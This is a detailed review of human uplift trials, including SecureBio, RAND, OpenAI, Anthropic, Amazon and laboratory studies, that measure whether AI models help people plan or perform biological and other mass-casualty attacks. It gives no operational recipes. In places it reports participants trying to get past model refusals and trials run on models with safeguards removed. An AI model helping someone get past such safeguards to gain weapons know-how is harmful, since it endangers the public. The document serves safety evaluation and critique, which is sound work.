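Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This figure comes from participants' notes rather than a survey question. A language model sorted the notes, looking for complaints about refusals and safety filters, and found none for 89.6% of these participants. The instructions for the notes asked about moments when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating but didn't mention refusals, so someone who met a refusal and moved on to the next chatbot might never have written it down.

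Many of the questions also gave the models little reason to refuse. SecureBio says that every technique in the VCT is a standard method used daily in beneficial research, and that it left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. But when the researchers also ran four models on their own on the long virology design task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% figure is therefore fair evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom stopped people from answering questions like these, though it shows little about requests with an openly harmful purpose.

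### How far to trust the result

The main weakness is the small number of participants. Ten people produced all the results on the multiple-choice and written questions, and usually only two of them worked on any given question. Switching participants between conditions removes differences in talent between the groups, but something a person learned from a chatbot could later help her answer a control question, which would make the measured uplift too small.

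Motivation could bias the results in the opposite direction. Everyone knew which condition they were in, since no placebo for a chatbot exists. The study paid participants by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this left people little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little incentive to persist. People used to working with a chatbot may give up early without one, which would make the control scores too low.

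Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the study, which changed the range of models available. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. LAB-Bench questions and answers were also online, which is a bigger concern because, for that benchmark, the researchers only asked participants not to look at the answers.

The comparison with experts favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, although a virologist with a puzzling result in a real laboratory would ask a colleague first.

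The long design task was the only one on which models gave no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, which they suspect explains the result. If they are right, much of the models' advantage on other tasks came from finding and selecting the right material. But only about 15 people attempted the task, and the researchers had accidentally left a required part out of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is weak evidence.

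These problems make the size of the uplift uncertain. They cast less doubt on whether the models helped, because low effort and a few leaked answers are unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 28% on the VCT.

### Biologists who did no better with a model

A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested whether a model could lead biologists to a danger they didn't already know about. Kevin Esvelt is an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio and co-authored the 2023 classroom exercise. He knew that a 299-page report was about to appear on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made entirely of mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The report would argue that they could be catastrophic, which most of its authors had doubted at first.

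Before the report was published, Esvelt gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict what would happen if somebody released such bacteria. He randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone. Copies of the same model graded the answers against a scoring guide based on the report.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
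| Ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A magazine article from 2010, for reference | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, which was almost inevitable with two people in the control group.

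In the fourth row, the model that failed to help ten biologists gave a largely correct analysis to Esvelt, who already knew the conclusion and tried not to give it away. The biologists had mostly accepted the model's first claims, some of which were wrong. Esvelt kept asking it to give examples and check its answers again, whether or not it had been right. He says his knowledge almost certainly helped him avoid unproductive tangents, and he can't rule out that he gave hints. The grader may also have favoured answers written by a copy of itself.

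Esvelt uses these results to propose four stages. A model may be unable to reason about a threat, able to reason about it only with someone who already knows of it, able to reveal it to an expert who doesn't, or able to reveal it to anyone. He places Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. He tested only one threat, and both models date from 2024, so the stages are a hypothesis about how models improve and provide little evidence about where current models stand.

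The experiment conflicts less with the study by Zhang and colleagues than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues used questions whose answers experts had already agreed on. Models were good at producing those answers, so deferring to a model helped. Esvelt's question was about a conclusion that had not yet been published, and deferring to the model hurt performance because its first answer was often wrong.

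### Answering questions and doing the work

The VCT measures how often someone picks the answer that a few virologists agreed was right. Experts averaged only 22.1% on it, even though SecureBio gave them questions from their own specialities. SecureBio's explanation is that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models have learned it from papers, forums and patents.

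Those same experts run virology experiments for a living even though they get nearly four in five questions wrong, so the test must leave out much of what makes them competent. For example, they can repeat an experiment, consult a colleague or recognize by eye that a culture looks unhealthy. A novice who scores 27.7% with a chatbot has outperformed them on what the test measures but has none of their other skills.

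The format also gives novices help they wouldn't have in a laboratory. An expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and included the details that matter, and the multiple-choice version also lists the possible answers. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where she gets stuck. That is plausible, but a test that begins at that point can't confirm it. The format can also understate a person's chances, because a wrong answer on a test is final, while in a laboratory she may be able to see that something failed and try again.

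When the task is to write code, however, a correct answer is the finished work, so the rise from 16.7% to 77.8% on one ABC-Bench task is closer to a real gain in ability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models do best, and exceed experts, on well-documented tasks that are mainly coding, and that they stay nearer the expert level on tasks that require biological creativity. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work from models of the same generation.

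## Studies in which people write plans and protocols

Planning trials cover more of what a would-be attacker would have to do than test questions, where the problem is already stated. Someone writing a plan has to work out the steps and foresee what could go wrong at each one. Plans are also harder to score, because nobody can carry them out to see whether they work, so specialists have to judge them by reading them.

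### RAND's red teams

In an early RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023. They wrote four scenarios and assigned each to three teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups planning a large biological attack. One team had only the internet, the second also had a chatbot labeled LLM A, and the third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

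Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, which Mouton and colleagues then combined:

- **Viability** = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, a geometric mean, penalizes a plan that is weak in either operations or biology. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

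| Condition | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot conditions together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. All three p-values are well above the customary threshold of 0.05.

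The result is very uncertain because there were only 12 plans. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it is fairly good evidence against a large one. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan at about 4.3, and a score of 4 means that a plan has multiple flaws.

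Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond what language models could then assist with, but their interviews and chat logs support a narrower conclusion about two public products, including their refusals. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching, and one team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time checking what it told them. The trial is weaker evidence of what the same models could have done for someone they did not refuse.

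Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They had a chatbot but produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. The third team was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24.

Mouton and colleagues attribute that score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, although it could suggest that skilled users can get much more from a model. The team also started late, so only four specialists scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, the team would have scored below the best of the regular teams. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a chatbot, which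 is a good reason to use more teams or to test individuals.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested people individually. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4.

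Each person did five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks around different agents, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. An answer that missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same part, since a real attempt would already have failed.

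| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on originality, on how hard people thought the tasks were, or on speed. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes in either condition. A language model halved the time in the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, but participants in that experiment needed two numbers, while OpenAI's had to write a full procedure. The gain in completeness may be partly an effect of style. OpenAI points out that models write at length, while a person who searches may find a detail and not record it.

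The biologists gained more from the model than the students did, but the two groups used different models. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The biologists' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, the more compliant model, or both, and we can't tell which from this trial.

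None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real effect. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, one for each combination of two groups of people, five measures and five tasks. If GPT-4 made no difference, two or three of them would still look significant on average. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

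OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI should not have applied the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction suits a researcher who tests many unrelated hypotheses and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test. He thought OpenAI had made an honest mistake that led it to understate the risk.

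He is largely right about this. The five tasks were parts of one process, so it makes sense to add up the scores, and correcting for dozens of small comparisons makes a consistent effect very hard to detect. Some doubt remains because OpenAI listed five measures without naming total accuracy as the main one, and a researcher who chooses the main measure after seeing the data can pick a favourable one, although almost anyone would have chosen accuracy first. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they check only for improvement.

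Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that in all five tasks, more biologists reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 biologists did every task. If the 25 with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better at this kind of work, they would tend to do better in all five.

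He also points to the formulation task, in which 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He describes this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. But if GPT-4 had no effect and the five successes fell at random among the 50 people, four or more would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also chose the most striking of the five tasks, and the Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

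A version of GPT-4 without refusals probably helped biologists a little with written tasks. OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", is harder to defend because a non-significant result can't set an upper limit on the effect, especially in a trial that OpenAI says could detect only very large effects. OpenAI and Marcus agree that missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. OpenAI applied that reasoning to future studies but used the conventional tests for this one.

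Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because the trial tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create anything with it.

The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that before launching o1-preview in 2024, OpenAI found it significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan a CBRN attack, which had not been true of GPT-4o or older models. OpenAI maintained that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices, but the post argues that the test results did not clearly establish this.

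### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has tested a series of Claude models in this way. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, it asked people to write a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, summarizes the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

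Gupta and colleagues, comparing the study with their own, report that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The ratio of 2.53 implies that the control group averaged less than 40% of the available points. The groups were very small. In a group of eight, one person who scores 40 points above the others raises the average by 5 points.

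Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI examines whether the company's tests supported that decision. A planning trial with ten people per group could not have settled the question by itself, but it gave Anthropic a reason not to dismiss the risk.

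Anthropic also runs a harder trial for experts, in which people with PhD-level training write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic considers this task representative of the specialized knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Graders score each protocol and count its *critical failures*, mistakes any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable, up to a maximum of 18.

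Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests, compares Opus 4.5 with two earlier models. The control scores and differences in the table are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

| Model available to the experts | Average score with the model | Control group's score | Ratio | Difference | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
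| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio of the two groups' scores barely changed because the control group improved too, but the difference between the scores grew by half. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic attributes the higher control score to the extra time. Experts with only a browser can evidently compensate in part for not having a model if they have longer to read. This matters for interpreting any short trial, because a person planning harm could spend months.

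Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as important signals: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The control group averaged 0.34, so a ratio of 2 required an average score of about 0.678. The experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668. That 0.01 gap is much too small to be meaningful, so the result isn't a clear pass. The average number of critical failures was further from its limit.

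Anthropic calls these limits highly conservative, because a protocol with four critical failures would still fail. It adds that skill at writing protocols may not predict laboratory success well. Both points are fair, but an average of 5.8 failures doesn't show how the failures were spread among participants. If most protocols had eight and a few had one, the few would be the main concern, because an expert can often find and fix a single mistake. Marcus similarly argued about GPT-4 that one capable person who gets past the last obstacle matters more than the group average.

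Anthropic ran more trials in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two, Anthropic's virology protocol trial and a creative biology trial. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reports trials in which PhD-level biologists with model access averaged 0.64 of the available points, against 0.37 for biologists with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable.

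The ratio for Mythos Preview is about 1.7, lower than the ratio for Opus 4.5. A change in the task, the scoring or the control group can affect the ratio as much as a change in the model, so the lower ratio does not mean the newer model helps less. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, so none of these results shows the limit of what its models can do now.

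Anthropic tested Opus 4 without its safeguards to find out how much the model could help if they failed, so the results also don't describe what an ordinary customer gets. The distinction became explicit in 2026, when Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards against biological and cyber misuse.

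The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely as non-experts using only the internet to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology task. This ratio is not comparable with Anthropic's because AISI measured the chance that a protocol meets a standard, while Anthropic averaged scores that include partial credit. A low success rate in the internet-only group may account for part of AISI's large ratio.

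### Amazon's study, step by step

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these planning studies, with 527 participants in four fields. They also separate two kinds of help from a model that the earlier trials did not clearly distinguish. They call help with writing a plan from scratch *generative uplift*, and help with improving an existing plan *revisionist uplift*.

The researchers invited over 7,000 people and checked the education and experience of more than 2,000 who registered. Participants in the chemical and radiological fields, like those in the biological field, needed some coursework but could not have finished a degree. The researchers reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice and that specialists would not need it. The nuclear field had no minimum because its scenario was about smuggling material, which ordinary courses don't teach.

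Each field then had three groups, most of them with about 45 people:

- The *search group* wrote a plan on the first day with an ordinary search engine.
- The *model group* wrote a plan on the first day with the model.
- The *crossover group* wrote a plan on the first day with a search engine and revised it on a second day with the model.

Participants received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget, and filled in a form organized by the stages of an attack. They worked for six hours on the first day and four on the second. Staff removed phrases that would have revealed the use of a model, such as "the LLM told me", before sending the plans to the graders. At least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan, and others joined when the scores differed widely. They rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the probability of success,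 for separate stages and for the whole plan.

Gupta and colleagues calculated the two kinds of uplift from different comparisons:

- **Generative uplift** = model group's average − average of all the plans written with search on the first day
- **Revisionist uplift** = crossover group's average on the second day − the same group's average on the first day

Uplift counted as *material* only if, on at least one measure, the generative and revisionist differences were each statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and each at least 10% of the scale. On a probability scale, 10% means 10 percentage points.

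| Field | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level or better | Specialists' estimate that the plan would deliver the weapon or material | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |

The estimates in the third column are averages for plans written or revised with the model. Where technical and operational specialists disagreed, the table shows the lower figure.

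Instruction quality was almost the same in the chemical and radiological fields, but only the radiological field passed the test for material uplift. In the chemical field, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans, but not enough to pass the test, and it gave no gain over search on the technical parts.

The most likely explanation is that people with a search engine also wrote fairly good chemical plans. The expert-level ratings can't confirm this, because the specialists considered only plans made with the model for that rating, so nobody knows what share of the search group's plans would have earned it.

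An expert-level rating is also weak evidence that a plan is dangerous. Specialists rated more than two-thirds of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level instruction, but technical specialists gave them only about an 11% chance of delivering the weapon. A plan that explains the chemistry well can still fail on the practical steps.

Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had a search engine "instead". If that means the model group had no search engine, the study compared the model alone with search alone in all four fields, and did not measure what a model adds to search. Real users can have both, so the study could then understate the uplift available to them.

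### Whether the rule for material uplift is too strict

Under the rule, a model must help with both writing a plan and revising one. Gupta and colleagues argue that an improvement is more likely to be real if the two comparisons agree. Their caution is reasonable because they measured several things at each stage of an attack, and any one of them could have triggered the finding.

But a person planning harm can choose how to use a model. If it helps her a great deal when she starts from nothing, that matters even if it would help less with a finished draft. In at least one field, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. The rule counts this as no material uplift, even though the model significantly improved one kind of work.

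Requiring two positive results also makes a real effect easier to miss. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. In a safety test, missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction makes a miss even more likely.

The revisionist comparison has a flaw of its own, because nobody revised a plan with search alone. The crossover group had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours and a chance to reconsider its earlier work. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. So the rule combines a sound comparison between randomly comparable groups with one that may exaggerate the model's effect, and treats them as equally necessary. (Gupta and colleagues balanced the groups by earlier experience with language models, which helps, although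 they do not describe a random assignment in detail.)

The requirement that a difference be at least 10% of the scale is also hard to meet when success is unlikely. Technical specialists gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans written with search had no chance at all, the difference would be 7 points, which is too small to meet the requirement on that measure. The biological plans could still have met it on other measures, such as the accuracy of a single stage. A fixed minimum is sensible for scores on an 11-point scale, but a rise of a few points in the small probability of a mass-casualty attack might matter a great deal.

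The rule is therefore too strict for an early warning. A better rule would treat a significant and sizeable generative uplift as enough to call for safeguards. It would not give the revisionist result much weight until the study had added a group that revises its plans with search alone. The present rule is better suited to confirming uplift that a more sensitive test has already suggested. Its strictness makes its one positive finding, in the radiological field, more convincing.

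### When developers test their own models

Amazon wrote the rule, applied it to its own model and decided what to do about the result. Its partner, the consultancy Nemesys Insights, supplied expertise in the four fields, but its staff are co-authors, not outside reviewers. A company in this position benefits when a test finds no uplift, and choices such as the 10% minimum can determine the outcome.

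Several features of the study limit that problem. Gupta and colleagues say they fixed the criteria in advance, and the graders did not know which plans came from the model. The company also published a result against its own interest. After the radiological finding, it trained the model on examples aimed at the issue, updated its content filter, and tested again with the same framework.

The retest is the least convincing part. Gupta and colleagues report in one sentence that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, and they give no scores or number of participants. A reader can't tell whether the uplift disappeared or fell just below the thresholds. If it fell because the model now refuses the relevant questions, the improvement lasts only as long as the model keeps refusing. Because the paper does not name the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

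Testing by outsiders also has drawbacks. RAND was independent of the companies whose chatbots it tested, but its teams had to deal with refusals, so the trial could not show what the models could do if they did not refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon could test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic could supply versions that did not refuse. An outside group needs the developer's cooperation to do either.

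OpenAI and Anthropic hired outside firms, Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte, to design or grade their trials. This could keep the grading honest, but the developers still chose what to publish and how to describe it. The dispute over GPT-4 shows how much the description can matter. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's conclusion because the company had published its group sizes, its test methods and the footnote about total accuracy. Amazon published only one sentence about its retest, which doesn't give critics enough detail to do the same.

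Many developers have published less than that. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it examined (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI). OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before, so the comparison presumably counted only tests of more recent models. For most of the leading models of mid-2025, the developer had published no trial showing whether people planned better with the model than without it.

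## Studies in the laboratory, and why the help fell short

In a laboratory study, researchers can see whether a procedure worked, for example by whether the cells survived, while graders of a written plan can only estimate whether it would work. Laboratory studies also require tacit knowledge, which written tasks mostly leave out. But they take months to prepare, and the few published before 2026 involved at most ten people or were short.

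### A pilot with ten people

One of these took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gave ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab a routine three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Each day's work depends on the day before. Five people, chosen at random, had the internet without AI. The other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1.

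On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three people in the other group had succeeded by then.

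Specialists also helped people in both groups who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, which makes the groups even harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but acknowledge that the task was too easy to measure it well, since people without AI could mostly finish it.

The observations are more useful than the counts because they include two problems that would not show up in a written test. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

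### The Active Site trial

A much larger study followed in the summer of 2025, when Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, compares biology benchmarks to a driver's manual, which a person can memorize without being able to drive.

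Most participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The *internet group* of 76 people could use ordinary websites, videos and search engines, with AI summaries blocked. The *model group* of 77 had the same resources plus the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added in August.

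The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous prompts or answers. Blocked answers therefore can't explain a poor result, though they might in RAND's test of two public chatbots from 2023.

Participants received little more than a goal for each task. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and learn to operate the equipment. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help, and neither group could message outsiders or post questions on forums. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

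Three of the five tasks formed the *core sequence*, which resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main measure. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

| Task | Internet group | Model group | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4.2 | 1.05 |
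| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | +3.8 | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The model group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five tasks but a slightly lower one on the core sequence, which four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed. None of the differences was statistically significant.

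Models probably helped with cell culture, the task that came closest to a statistically significant difference (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because random assignment balances the full groups, not the people who keep attending. However, 64 people remained in each group, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. The model group also completed the task about six days sooner on average.

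The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the developers of the tested models, paid for part of the trial. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The registered main measure and the blind assessment also made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

### What the result rules out

For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. An uplift that large is very unlikely for these novices, with these models and an eight-week limit.

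The ratio is much less certain because, as the first section explained, a trial with so few successes would probably miss a true doubling. The conclusion therefore depends on the measure. Models did not enable large numbers of beginners to finish the sequence, but they may have doubled or halved a small chance of success.

The same distinction applies to the forecasts people made before they knew the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

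| Median forecast for the core sequence | Internet group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents' forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with a model was clearly too high. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for novices like these is probably between about 2% and 13%. But respondents may have been right about the ratio. They forecast 12% success without a model, which implies that models would multiply success by 2.25, and the trial's results don't rule that out.

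To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. On a "typical" task of this kind, meaning one that the trial did not include, they estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (A *credible interval* contains the true value with the stated probability, provided that the assumptions of the statistical model are right. Its upper end equals that of the confidence interval for the core sequence only by coincidence.)

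The same analysis puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, although fewer people completed it with models (four) than without (five). This is because the analysis draws on all five tasks, and the model group was ahead on four of them. It treats the difference between four and five successes as mostly noise, which is reasonable with numbers this small. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it still leaves about a one in seven chance that models gave no help on a typical task. The best single guess is a modest benefit, but the data can't support a firmer conclusion.

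### Getting further without finishing

Counting only completed tasks treats a person who failed at the last step like one who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of the DNA task.

The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because they are no more independent than the five tasks in OpenAI's trial. The same people appear in all of them, and anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Some steps also take little skill. A participant completes one by saying she has started, and another by requesting materials, even if they are the wrong ones.

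The result also depends on which steps are compared. For each task, the researchers had preregistered a milestone, a partial result that came relatively late in the procedure. On virus production, 13.2% of the internet group and 13.0% of the model group reached it, so the lead disappears by that measure. An analysis that accounts for the dependence between steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

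Models therefore probably helped people start and make progress. This would matter most to someone with more than eight weeks, because a person who has reached a late step may go on to finish. The trial can't show how many participants would have finished with more time.

The setting was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they worked only four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a determined person could take as long as she liked.

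### How people used the models

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used chatbots more than any single website, yet both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which a written answer can only describe. However, the votes for AI were split among three companies' chatbots, each compared with YouTube separately, so YouTube's lead doesn't mean that people found video more helpful than all the chatbots combined.

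Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Since both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

The users also didn't use everything the models could do. A chatbot can examine a photograph of a failing experiment, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. METR points out that a trial like this measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Novices can do much worse with a model than the model does alone, as the written tests showed.

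However, participants who exchanged more text with the models, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Extra use may still have helped, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, but the result doesn't support the idea that heavier use would have been enough. What participants asked, and whether the answers were right, may have mattered more.

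### Wrong advice before the work began

The DNA task is the best place to look for bad advice, because it was the only one on which the model group did worse. Before handling anything, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and choose a method for joining them. This doesn't require hands-on skill, and all the necessary information is in text files, so a model should be able to help.

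According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to complete the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work, where a lack of practice would matter.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenge that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and had been coded as successful because the right ones were among them. They then read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had used the right pieces with an unsuitable method.

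| Model group, DNA task | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

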